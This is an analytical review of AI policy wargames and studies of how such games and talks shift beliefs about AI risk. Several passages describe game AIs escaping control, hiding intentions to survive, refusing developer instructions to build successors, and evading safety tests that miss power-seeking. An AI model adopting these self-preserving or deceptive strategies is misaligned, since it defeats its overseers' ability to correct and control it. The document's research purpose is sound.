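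Other researchers at RAND have examined the same choice without players. A model published by RAND compares the expected benefits of being first with the shared risks, such as uncontrolled AI and war between great powers. It implies that countries will have reasons to speed up until they can coordinate based on a common understanding of those risks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage is itself dangerous because it could drive an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the example above, a country that could survive coming second would value coming first less and have less reason to gamble.

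### Who attacked, and who knows what the AI can do

In Robot Insurgency, the players' response depended mainly on who had carried out the attack. Smith and colleagues report that players considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an uncontrolled AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The first response conflicted with the other two, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

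Players looked for measures that would make sense in every case. They suggested protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The report is more precise than the Intelligence Rising study because it gives the number of runs in which some topics came up. In all four runs, players looked for ways to strike back at the AI and wanted international cooperation against it, including with China. They also thought a private channel to Beijing should exist before such a crisis. In two runs, they discussed the public's reaction and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. In every run, the attack by uncontrolled AI led at least some players to want plans for developing defensive AI quickly.

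Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Agreement among all four groups is therefore some evidence that officials and analysts see this crisis in similar ways. It is weaker evidence that a real government would cooperate with China, because players already knew from the script who the common enemy was, and nobody played a Chinese government that might refuse.

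Viral Uplift has been run the most times. According to Shenk and colleagues, players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural pandemic. They disagreed about whether AI merely worsens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether governments should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The crisis also included a race, in which states and other groups tried to acquire similar viral weapons rather than AGI.

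In the exercises described by Shamir and colleagues, criminals used a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The state had publicly supported and funded the model's developer, so for European officials, acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials couldn't judge the model's risks independently, so they depended on the company's assessments. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand.

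In the second turn, a rival released a model with the same abilities and few safeguards. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. The government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company, and international negotiations were too slow to help.

The European sessions are a useful follow-up to Two Moonshots, in which American players considered giving a leading AI company money, energy and data. The European players started after a government had backed its national champion, and found that the government had little independent information about what it had paid for. They concluded that public funding should come with a duty to share information, which the American committee could have made a condition of its help.

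RAND has also used games to study people outside government. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five tabletop exercises, interviews and a literature review. It recommends, for example, that investors, insurers and large customers reward AI developers for good safety practices. Because the report combines the three kinds of evidence, it is hard to judge how much the exercises contributed.

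### The missing tally for the AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project has not published a tally of how its own games ended. The public record consists of participants' accounts and stories in online discussions. Readers can learn from these that humans won one game and AIs won another, but not how often each side wins.

The stories people retell are probably not typical, because a game in which the AI obeyed and two governments signed a sensible treaty would be less likely to be passed on. One person who asked online whether a collection of stories existed said the few they had heard were interesting and very funny, and other players replied with more.

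The organisers reported one of the best-known stories, in which misaligned AIs refused to build successors they couldn't control. People who discussed it disagreed about whether real AIs would behave this way. One objection was that AIs would face the same pressures as their developers. If one company's AI refuses, another's may go ahead, and companies will tend to select AIs that believe their safety methods are good enough, since those AIs get more research done. One reply was that humans race partly because they are unsure whether the danger is real. More capable AIs should be better at settling this, and perhaps also at coordinating with one another.

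Another objection is that the refusal makes sense only if controlling a successor is extremely hard. If the problem is only slightly beyond human ability, a slightly smarter AI might solve it and then proceed. The reply was that such an AI would still have stopped to work on safety when its developers had told it to work on capabilities, so it would have refused anyway, at least for a while.

The game can't settle this argument because a human decided what the AIs would do. An idea that occurs to one clever player in one session may never occur to an AI, or may occur to all of them. But the story added a possibility missing from *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its interests.

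The project could easily compile a tally by publishing, for each game, the AI's opening goals, the version of the scenario, who held power at the end and whether the game finished or ran out of time. The opening goals are essential, because many human victories would mean little if the dice had mostly produced friendly AIs. Even 30 games would give only a rough estimate of how often humans win. If they won 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent.

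### Which patterns survive a change of rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues hoped that other teams would develop their own AI role-plays so that researchers could compare the results. The three formats now allow a rough comparison. A pattern that appears under several sets of rules is less likely to be caused by any one set.

| Pattern | Where it appeared | What the rules contributed |
|---|---|---|
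| Developers race | All three formats | Scoring rewards it in Intelligence Rising; the briefing or script starts it in the AI 2027 exercise and Two Moonshots |
| Blocs along national lines | Mainly Intelligence Rising | Each country has one government and one company |
| Theft of AI models | Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercise | Teams have cyber scores in the first; China may start with a stolen model in the second |
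| Agreements that fail | Mainly Intelligence Rising | The facilitator may ask players in secret whether they will cheat |
| Drastic measures to avoid losing | Intelligence Rising and Two Moonshots | Losing teams have nothing to protect in the first; players in the second only give advice |
| Governments that can't check technical claims | All three formats | RAND's notetakers look for missing capabilities |

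Racing is the most common pattern, but also the one the designers did most to produce. The players in Two Moonshots, who acted as a government committee and had no score to maximise, disagreed about whether to speed up. The company teams in Intelligence Rising almost always sped up. This difference suggests that victory conditions explain some of the racing in Intelligence Rising, but the comparison doesn't show how much, because companies and government committees also have different interests.

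Both groups expected theft and designed their games accordingly, so its appearance in both does not amount to two independent findings. Its frequency mostly reflects what the designers believed about computer security. The players' reactions are more informative, because people who knew the rules repeatedly put too little into protecting their research.

The evidence that players are willing to take drastic action is stronger. Losing teams in Intelligence Rising attacked, and officials and analysts in Two Moonshots, whose game had no score or final dice roll, considered risking a crisis with China. In both games, the people most willing to take such risks believed that the winner's advantage would last. Each game's rules could explain its own result, but not why the same belief mattered in both. Players may have brought the belief with them, since in both games they came largely from circles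 where people talk about decisive advantages from AI.

Cooperation varied most from game to game. It usually failed in Intelligence Rising and succeeded in the AI Futures Project's game with a cautious American government. In Robot Insurgency, every group preferred it once players knew that an AI was to blame. In the last two games, the organisers had either told at least one powerful government that AI was a serious danger or shown it such a danger. In Intelligence Rising, each team had to persuade the others of the danger while trying to beat them.

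The most useful pattern for a government is probably the players' inability to check technical claims. American players could not tell whether a company had built AGI, European officials relied on a developer's account of its own model, and the company in one AI 2027 game ran safety tests that missed an AI's power-seeking. RAND's reports are more likely to include such gaps because its notetakers listen for them. But the gap appeared in different countries and crises, and a government can check whether it has the problem without running a game, by asking its own experts to evaluate a new model and seeing whether they can.

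## What participants say they learned

Participants in these games often write afterwards about what they learned. Their lessons fall into five kinds, and each kind needs a different check.

| Kind of lesson | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact | Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips | Look it up |
| A new view of another actor's incentives | A company would hide a breakthrough from its own government | Ask people who have held the job |
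| A changed estimate | A treaty is less likely to last than the player thought | Compare it with other forecasts, then wait |
| A changed plan | Start negotiating much earlier | See whether the player does |
| A feeling of urgency | There is less time than it seemed | Ask the player again months later |

Participants who publish accounts report learning few plain facts, probably because most of them already follow AI closely. They write much more about incentives.

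### The race from another seat

Adler was already worried about misaligned AI when he played one in the game. He published a post about the danger of an AI with a survival instinct in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, on 11 June 2025. His account of the game, in which the dice gave his AI that instinct, followed on 24 June. He described seeing what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI as the new part. Someone can believe for years that an AI might protect itself without working out what it should conceal, whom it should help and when it should wait.

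Adler warns that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his. A plan that worked for him would probably also work for a superintelligence, if the facilitator judged it fairly. But the failure of one of his plans is little reassurance, because a smarter AI might have found another that worked.

The facilitator and three players all described the online Intelligence Rising session with the failed treaty. The teams had spent six years of game time negotiating the treaty. China then came close to winning through cyber power. The person playing the United States agreed to ignore Alphabet's work on cyber weapons, which the treaty banned, but Alphabet used the opportunity to try to build AGI instead. The American team had already used both of its actions for the turn. The player had about two minutes to respond and thought of sending the army into Alphabet too late. China attacked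 Alphabet's headquarters, the United States responded with nuclear weapons, and a China-led coalition won.

The players drew different lessons from the same collapse. The American player was unnerved by how easily a slim chance of winning had outweighed a sincere wish to cooperate, and regretted not looking harder for another way to stop China. The person playing Alphabet regretted doing the research openly and without first building support for it. The person playing China concluded that leaders who hide their intentions and make easy gestures of goodwill can beat leaders who are open about their good intentions. This player had left a no-hacking promise out of a redrafted treaty, and the American player had been too rushed to notice.

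Detailed accounts like these show how a lesson came about, so readers can judge how much of it depends on the rules. A real president does not run out of actions for two years, so the paralysis was partly a result of the game's action limit. The temptation to break a treaty when a rival is about to win depends less on that limit, though the scoring made the temptation stronger. The players also doubted how realistically they had played their roles. The player representing the United States had wavered between imitating a real administration and playing an altruist who had infiltrated it. The player representing China suspected that real Chinese politicians care less about their reputation abroad and more about keeping their positions at home.

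### Estimates after a lucky ending

In *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, describes an early version of Kokotajlo's exercise, played at a conference in November 2024. He played OpenAI and behaved as he thought Sam Altman would. After a die roll took control of a combined American AI project away from Altman, Mowshowitz played Elon Musk instead.

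Mowshowitz had expected that, at some point in a takeoff, people would feel some pull towards trusting their AIs and accepting that everyone is doomed if the AIs turn out to be misaligned. His main lesson was that this pull was stronger than he had realised. Anyone who kept decisions in human hands would lose to rivals who delegated them, so the AIs only had to seem helpful to be trusted, and nobody could safely hold back unless everyone did. The player who compared the two games with a cautious government also noticed that people needed AI advisers to keep up. This second account makes the pattern less likely to be an accident of one group, but both players were in games from the same designers.

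The game ended well only because the opening roll gave the AIs nearly ideal values. Mowshowitz thinks misaligned AIs are far more likely and would have won, since the pause players arranged at the end was too loose to work. But he also noticed that humans could have caused a bad outcome even with these AIs, and concluded that preventing this deserves priority too.

How much priority to give to preventing war or a power grab depends on how likely AI is to be friendly. The game doesn't provide an estimate of that likelihood, or of how often war or a power grab would spoil a future with friendly AI. Suppose, for illustration, that they would spoil 30 per cent of such futures. Preventing this would raise humanity's overall chances of a good outcome by 3 percentage points if friendly AI has a 10 per cent chance, but by 18 points if it has a 60 per cent chance.

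Mowshowitz also found that the result depended heavily on when the AIs gained certain abilities, especially superhuman persuasion. The game assumes that such persuasion is possible, so playing it cannot settle whether it is. At the same conference, he had argued with people who thought humans were already close to the limit of persuasiveness, and had failed to convince them.

### The game on AGI and animal welfare

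Sentient Futures ran a game in Warsaw to test whether the animal movement's strategies would survive fast AI progress and international tension. The 19 movement leaders played most roles in pairs. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes the story in detail. It opens under a Vance administration, as China introduces Golden Wing, an AI system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa.

In the first round, the American government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. It also refused to import Golden Wing chicken, so American meat companies built their own similar systems. The European Union blocked the chicken on regulatory grounds, and China responded by offering a cage-free version. Animal advocates ran huge campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa but had little effect on shoppers, who could now easily buy cheap chicken. An attempted undercover investigation in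 China failed.

Some tactics worked for a while. Vegan employees of a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and briefly got results. After the second round, American laboratories announced AGI, which made the strikers replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them. Other employees of AI companies had grown very rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars. Meanwhile, the meat industry's lobbyists persuaded the government to act against animal groups. Some groups lost their non-profit status, and major funders stopped supporting animal rights organisations. The coalition that welfare and rights groups had formed early on then became essential. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president.

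War risk, unemployment and rising prices made governments care most about food supplies. This helped alternative proteins outside the United States, because many countries came to treat them as strategic infrastructure, but it left little interest in how farmers treated animals. To save feed, China's government wanted people to switch from pork to chicken, but people were attached to pork. Because chickens are small, the switch would also mean killing many more animals for the same amount of meat, and players wondered whether advocates should encourage people to keep eating pork.

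The participants' lessons were mostly about strategy, though one reaction was "The game made me sad." One participant said that ordinary movement tactics had "lost all potency" and had no time to work, and now believed that the chance to influence the future for animals was closing fast. Another wanted the movement to stop relying on what had worked in the past ten years and ask what would work in the next five. Cooperation with farming-technology companies on genetics and welfare monitoring seemed possible, though one player found it deeply unsatisfying to depend on that alone.

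The lesson about time depends on the organisers' choices. Four rounds in three hours leave at most 45 minutes for each, and a campaign that needs a decade to change public opinion can't succeed in such a game. The lesson is important if AI does advance as fast as it did in the game, but playing the game can't show whether it will. Luck also mattered. One government team chose the first-round ban, which the organisers described as devastating, and another team might never have thought of it.

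While the players dealt with chickens, the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, and China expanded its own production and arranged to get components from Europe. The two countries' agreement to pause AI development soon collapsed. By the last round, China was stockpiling food and a world war seemed close. Sentient Futures reports that all its runs ended in escalation between the two powers, and one participant found it striking that both versions of the animal game ended this way. The repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because the runs had the same organisers and a basic design taken from an exercise about an American-Chinese race.

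The organisers were cautious about their results. They called their opening forecast amateur, offered the outcomes as a starting point for discussing strategy, and warned that the game was only as good as the players' ability to imagine their characters' views. They were less cautious about realism, and thought their strangest events had become less implausible because an assassin killed the political activist Charlie Kirk the day after the game and there had been a threat earlier in the year to remove non-profit status. These incidents show that political violence and pressure on charities can happen, but they are not evidence that AGI would cause either.

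### Plans that came out of games

Based on the session with 19 leaders, Sentient Futures advised animal groups to build relationships with AI companies, prepare for sudden large donations, and be ready to mobilise workers displaced by AGI.

The best-documented change of plan among players is deciding to make another game. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* (2026) is by a game designer who joined about 40 players in Berkeley for a three-round game called The Endgame and then began designing a larger one. One of the people behind *Rehearsing the Future* took part in a pandemic drill and an exercise on AI and foreign policy before helping to build a digital simulation of an election crisis.

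The AI Futures Project lists tabletop exercises among the influences on *Plan A*, its proposal for delaying superintelligence, along with conversations with experts at AI companies, direct experience at OpenAI and discussions with policymakers. Any of these could have led to the same proposal, so it is unknown how much the exercises contributed.

### Urgency as the intended lesson

Some organisers set out to make players feel urgency. TIME's *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Human-level AI was a year away in the game, but no team put any resources into safety research that turn. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe. The AI improved itself,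 escaped human control and killed everyone.

Ross Gruetzemacher, who ran the session, told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". The American player in the online session reacted this way, writing that they had never before had a gut feeling for how a disaster might come down to a couple of minutes. But the belief that very powerful AI will arrive soon and will probably be dangerous is part of the game's rules. A frightening session teaches players something they need to know if that belief is correct, but if it is wrong, a more effective session misleads them more.

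Participants' sense of urgency may also fade. Mowshowitz published his account within a week of playing, and the online players wrote theirs just as quickly, so these accounts can't show whether anyone still felt the same urgency six months later.

### Who writes and who stays quiet

Most of these accounts come from people who volunteered both to play and to write about it. As a hypothetical example, if 300 people play, 30 might change their minds about something important. If ten of those 30 and five of the others write about the game, two-thirds of the published accounts will report a change that only a tenth of the players experienced. The accounts can therefore show that players can learn a particular lesson, but not how many do. Surveying all participants is a better way to measure that, provided they are surveyed before the game as well as after.

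Critics mostly object to a game's design rather than its premise. The Berkeley designer found The Endgame "extremely interesting" but underdeveloped. Players didn't know what the game master would allow, and some were unsure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or people misusing a powerful model. Three players representing the public had little to do for two rounds, then attempted a coup. Another person played a 90-minute game and a session of the AI Futures Project's exercise that lasted more than six hours, and thought they had learned about as much from each. One sceptic distrusts such games in general because the organisers have so much freedom in arranging the scenario.

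The gloom in many accounts may come partly from who was playing. Someone told Mowshowitz that the one group resembling national-security professionals had played a game that was "rather hopeful in key ways", and he wanted to know whether this would happen again. This evidence is second-hand and concerns a single session.

First-hand accounts from government are scarce. RAND's reports combine the views of officials and analysts, so they don't show whether any particular official changed their mind. Members of Congress and their staff have played a related game at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes that game, in which players respond to AI-backed attacks on American infrastructure during a Taiwan crisis rather than race to build AGI. Curi uncovered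 "day after" planning by executives at AI companies, who do it in private.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, is probably the most senior official to discuss such an exercise publicly. He told TIME that in 2022 he started a process to plan for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among others, met in the White House Situation Room to try to anticipate American and Chinese moves and play them against each other under different conditions. Sullivan became more worried about AI during his time in office, and now considers it "a distinct possibility" that the darker view of the risk is correct. He does not attribute his increased worry to the exercises. Their details are classified, and he won't disclose how they ended.

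## Surveys and experiments on beliefs about AI

The makers of Intelligence Rising have surveyed players before and after games. CSER lists these surveys among its evaluation methods and says that papers based on them will follow shortly. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited one of these papers as forthcoming work by Mani and others. In the 2025 version of their study, they promised survey and interview results "in due course". As of early December 2026, the team does not seem to have published any of these results.

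The missing data could be large. Most of the 43 games in the study had 8 to 12 players, and the five conference games had 20 to 60 each, so roughly 400 to 750 people probably played. Even if only a third filled in both surveys, the sample would be larger than any described below.

The only public evidence so far on whether these games change players' beliefs is the impressions facilitators formed by talking with players during and just after games. The facilitators found that large changes are possible, which they had not expected when they began. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players became more willing to discuss transformative AI as a real possibility, and many became more humble about planning after other teams thwarted their intentions. Players often doubted that a single company could grow rich enough to control the future. Some players may have been too polite to tell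 an enthusiastic host that a four-hour game hadn't changed their views, and the facilitators themselves warn readers to treat these findings only as impressions.

### A survey from a different AI game

Nobody seems to have published a survey of players of the AI 2027 exercise. The closest thing is a questionnaire from Age of Intelligence, a game about AI and ethics at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*, by Palha, Bouwer and colleagues, describes a four-hour session with 30 people, in which teams representing countries and corporations negotiated over AI technologies while journalists and an activist watched. The game took place on 3 December 2024, according to the university's *Blog 7. Evaluation MEGA project*.

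Of the 28 people who answered, 11 said they had learned something about AI and ethics, 10 said they had learned a little, seven said they had learned nothing, and nobody chose "a lot". The researchers also asked about ten specific abilities, such as describing an ethical problem involving privacy. Depending on the ability, 21 to 43 per cent agreed that they had it after the game, while 32 to 57 per cent said they had it already. Players did worst at explaining and justifying ways to reduce the ethical risks, which 46 per cent said they could not do.

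These results are modest even though several players found the game gripping, which suggests that enjoyment is a poor measure of learning. But the researchers did not survey players before the game, so players had to remember what they had known before it. At least three respondents had helped to run the game rather than play it. The questionnaire also asked about knowledge, and someone can learn a lot about data protection without changing their estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

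### Deciding whether to bomb China

Measurements of beliefs about an AI race come from outside games. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment on 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many members discuss AI risk. About half of them, chosen at random, first imagined being the President of the United States. In the scenario, advisers report that a Chinese AI has begun to improve itself rapidly and that China will soon give it control of its military. They unanimously recommend an immediate strike, which 38 per cent of this group authorised. The whole group then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next 100 years. The remaining participants made the same estimates without reading about the crisis.

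| Event in the next 100 years | Estimate without the crisis | Estimate after the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher in the group that read about the crisis, and a combined test gave a *p*-value of 0.04. That figure is reliable only if the test accounted for each person answering four related questions. Someone who is hopeful about relations with China will tend to give four high answers, so 42 people do not provide 168 independent estimates. The write-up describes the test only as simple. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment was also likely to detect an effect only if it was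 very large, and studies this small often exaggerate the differences they do find.

If the effect is real, reading about the crisis may have persuaded people that a bad enough scare would make governments negotiate. However, the comparison group read nothing, so any text that made people think about the two countries for a few minutes, even one without a crisis, might have raised the estimates. Participants could also have guessed the purpose of the experiment, because a question about bombing China was followed by four about cooperating with it. Nobody asked them again later, so it is unclear whether any effect lasted.

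A game differs from this vignette mainly in what happens after the decision. The vignette ends once the imaginary president authorises or refuses the strike. In a game, somebody playing China would respond, and the president's player would have to deal with the consequences for several turns. Players also see agreements tested, and in Intelligence Rising somebody usually cheats on them, so a session might well lower these four estimates. Organisers could easily check this by asking their own players the same questions.

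### A talk about extinction

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

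Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the researchers converted each range to its midpoint, so a median in the 40–60 per cent range could rise only by jumping to 70. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

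Newcomers moved the most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' result comes from only two people who lowered their estimates. But if the general pattern holds for games, most published sessions were unlikely to produce a large effect, because their players worked on AI or were training to do so and already knew the arguments. The pattern itself is uncertain because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have underestimated how much they had known before.

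The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate was 50 per cent before anyone spoke, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who completed the first survey did not complete the second. If they left because the talk annoyed them, the published figures overstate its effect. Some who stayed may have felt that a higher number was expected of them, although they answered anonymously. The study had no comparison group and no survey after the second, and one of the two researchers gave the talk whose effect they were measuring.

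Still, asking the same question twice is a better method than asking people whether they have changed. Wilson gave people educational material about catastrophic AI risks, which they viewed for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation of AI. At Harvard, where people answered the same question twice, only 33 per cent gave a higher estimate after an hour. The audiences and questions were too different for a strict comparison, but it is easy to say yes to "are you more concerned now?", and many organisers ask something like it in a debrief.

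A talk and a game also persuade in different ways. Soares gave his audience reasons, which they could examine and reject one at a time. A player has to accept that AI will advance very fast, because the game depends on that assumption. Weeks later, a player may remember the ending vividly but not which parts of it the organisers had assumed.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. All 11 concerned participants and two of the 11 sceptics were specialists. The other nine sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. For eight weeks they read, wrote and argued, online and in video calls. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic spent 80.

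The concerned participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent. The sceptical participants' median rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent. Outside events contributed considerably to the small drop among the concerned. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of those six cited growing political and public attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

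Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could operate dangerously on their own. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

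The organisers recruited people who strongly disagreed with each other, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. The study also had no control group. But people who knew the subject barely changed their views after eight weeks of argument, which fits the Harvard result, where newcomers changed theirs after an hour.

The participants exchanged arguments but, unlike players in a game, never had to act on them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think experience often conveys the size and speed of AI-driven change better than abstract discussion does. A sceptic who has heard every argument for a fast takeoff has probably never played the president during one. If games can persuade people whom arguments don't, four hours of play should change such a sceptic's views more than 80 hours of debate did. If they can't, the large changes that facilitators noticed probably happened mainly among newcomers,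 who might have changed their views just as much after reading a good article.

### A study that could settle it

An adequate study would recruit people who are willing to play and randomly assign them either to a game or to reading and discussing the same scenario for the same length of time. Both groups would get the same facts about AI, so a difference between them would come from the playing. The readers should also meet in groups of 12, like the players, because an afternoon of conversation with well-informed strangers can change minds without any role-play. Organisers could promise the readers a game after the last survey so that they don't drop out in disappointment.

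Everyone would answer the same questions before the session, just after it and about six months later. The last survey matters most, because a gloomy ending could easily affect people's mood for only a few days. Opinions about AI change over six months anyway, so the comparison group is essential. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel whose members repeated their earlier forecasts after about a year. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" had grown from 38 to 53 per cent. If they had all played a game in between, the change might have been mistaken for an effect of the game.

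**How many people it needs.** Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, a standard deviation being a common measure of how widely people's answers are spread. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The usual formula for the number of people in each arm (each of the two groups being compared) is

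*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to those two percentages and *d* is the difference in standard deviations. With *d* = 0.5, this gives 63, and a small correction raises it to 64.

Sixty-four people in each arm would be enough if everyone played alone, but the 12 people in a session see the same story. If the AI kills everyone in that story, all 12 may leave more worried, so their answers contain less information than those of 12 people who played separately. The correlation within sessions, ρ, measures how alike their answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different sessions) to 1 (identical). The researchers have to multiply the sample by 1 + (12 − 1) × ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.1, so each arm needs about 134 people, or 12 sessions.

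| Correlation within a session | People in each arm | Sessions in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 99 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 134 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 205 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 275 | 23 |

Nobody has published this correlation for an AI game. It could well be higher than 0.1 in the AI 2027 exercise, where one group may see a successful treaty and another human extinction. It would probably be lower in a scripted Day After exercise, which gives every group the same crisis.

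The effect may also be smaller than half a standard deviation. If people's estimates of AI risk have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an assumption), half of that is 12.5 points, about twice the mean change at Harvard. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, or about 45 sessions in each arm. Researchers can reduce the number of people needed by adjusting for each person's answers in the survey before the game. If those answers correlate at 0.7 with later ones, the adjustment would roughly halve the number needed if everybody played alone (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). It saves less when people play in groups, because first answers don't predict how a session will turn out and the effect of a shared ending remains. The original 12 sessions therefore fall only to about nine.

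Twelve four-hour sessions in each arm would take about 1,150 hours of participants' time, less than RAND's series used in its first year. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, so at least one organiser could run even the larger version. The AI Futures Project would have to increase the 30 or so games it has reported by almost half.

Surveys of players should include some questions whose answers will be known within a year or two, such as whether the American and Chinese governments will have signed an agreement on advanced AI by a given date. Researchers can then check whether the players' forecasts became more accurate or only more alarming. They need dozens of these questions, however many people take part. If all 144 players raise their estimate of a treaty and no treaty comes, they have all made the same mistake, which is only weak evidence about their judgement in general.

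Accuracy on short-term questions is also a limited test of someone's broader outlook. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. So if a game leads players to expect superintelligence much earlier, the next year's results might not show whether they were right to change their minds.

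Conditional questions would help to separate the organisers' assumptions from what players might learn. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute gave eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters several hypothetical results from tests of AI, and asked what each would imply for the speed of progress and its effects on society. Game organisers could ask players, before and after the game, how likely it is that AI will automate AI research by 2028 and, separately, how likely a war over AI would be if it did. A change in the first answer would mostly reflect the speed of progress that the organisers chose. A change in the second would be more interesting, because players may have learned something about how governments would behave.

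Researchers should also ask about a few disasters unrelated to the game, such as a large earthquake in California. If players rate those as more likely after the game too, the game has darkened their mood. Someone other than the facilitator should collect the answers, so that players feel less need to please the facilitator.

Organisers of the AI 2027 exercise could test whether meeting a hostile AI in the game changes players' beliefs about real AI. They would not need a separate comparison group, because an opening dice roll randomly decides whether the AI is friendly. The roll carries no information about real AI systems, so once the debrief has revealed it, players who met a hostile AI should leave with the same average estimate of the real danger as players who met a friendly one. If the first group is more worried six months later, the roll has changed their beliefs. The test would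 need only a short questionnaire and a record of each roll, but it would take a few dozen games to detect anything but a large difference.

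## Experiments on scenarios and role-play outside AI

Psychologists have been testing parts of these games separately since the 1970s. They have asked people to imagine an event, read a detailed story, work through contrasting futures or negotiate in somebody else's role, and then measured the effect on their beliefs. Several of these studies randomly assigned people to different versions, and a few checked forecasts against what later happened. Nobody seems to have done either with players of an AI race game.

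### Imagining an event

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 students shortly before the 1976 American presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. The first group then gave Carter a better chance than the second group did, although neither had learned anything new about the candidates.

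Carroll attributes this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. Another explanation is that people who imagine an event also think up reasons for it, and those reasons persuade them. To check this, Carroll asked some students to explain the imagined result as well. Their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it.

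In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl, a prestigious end-of-season game. But the two groups did not differ in the win-loss records they predicted. Imagination may affect beliefs about a single striking event more than estimates of a less vivid quantity, though one experiment is weak evidence for this.

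Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found the same effect in 1982 with more personal events. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Imagining also affected what people did. Nearly half of the householders who had pictured themselves using cable television later subscribed, compared with about a fifth of those who had only heard about its advantages.

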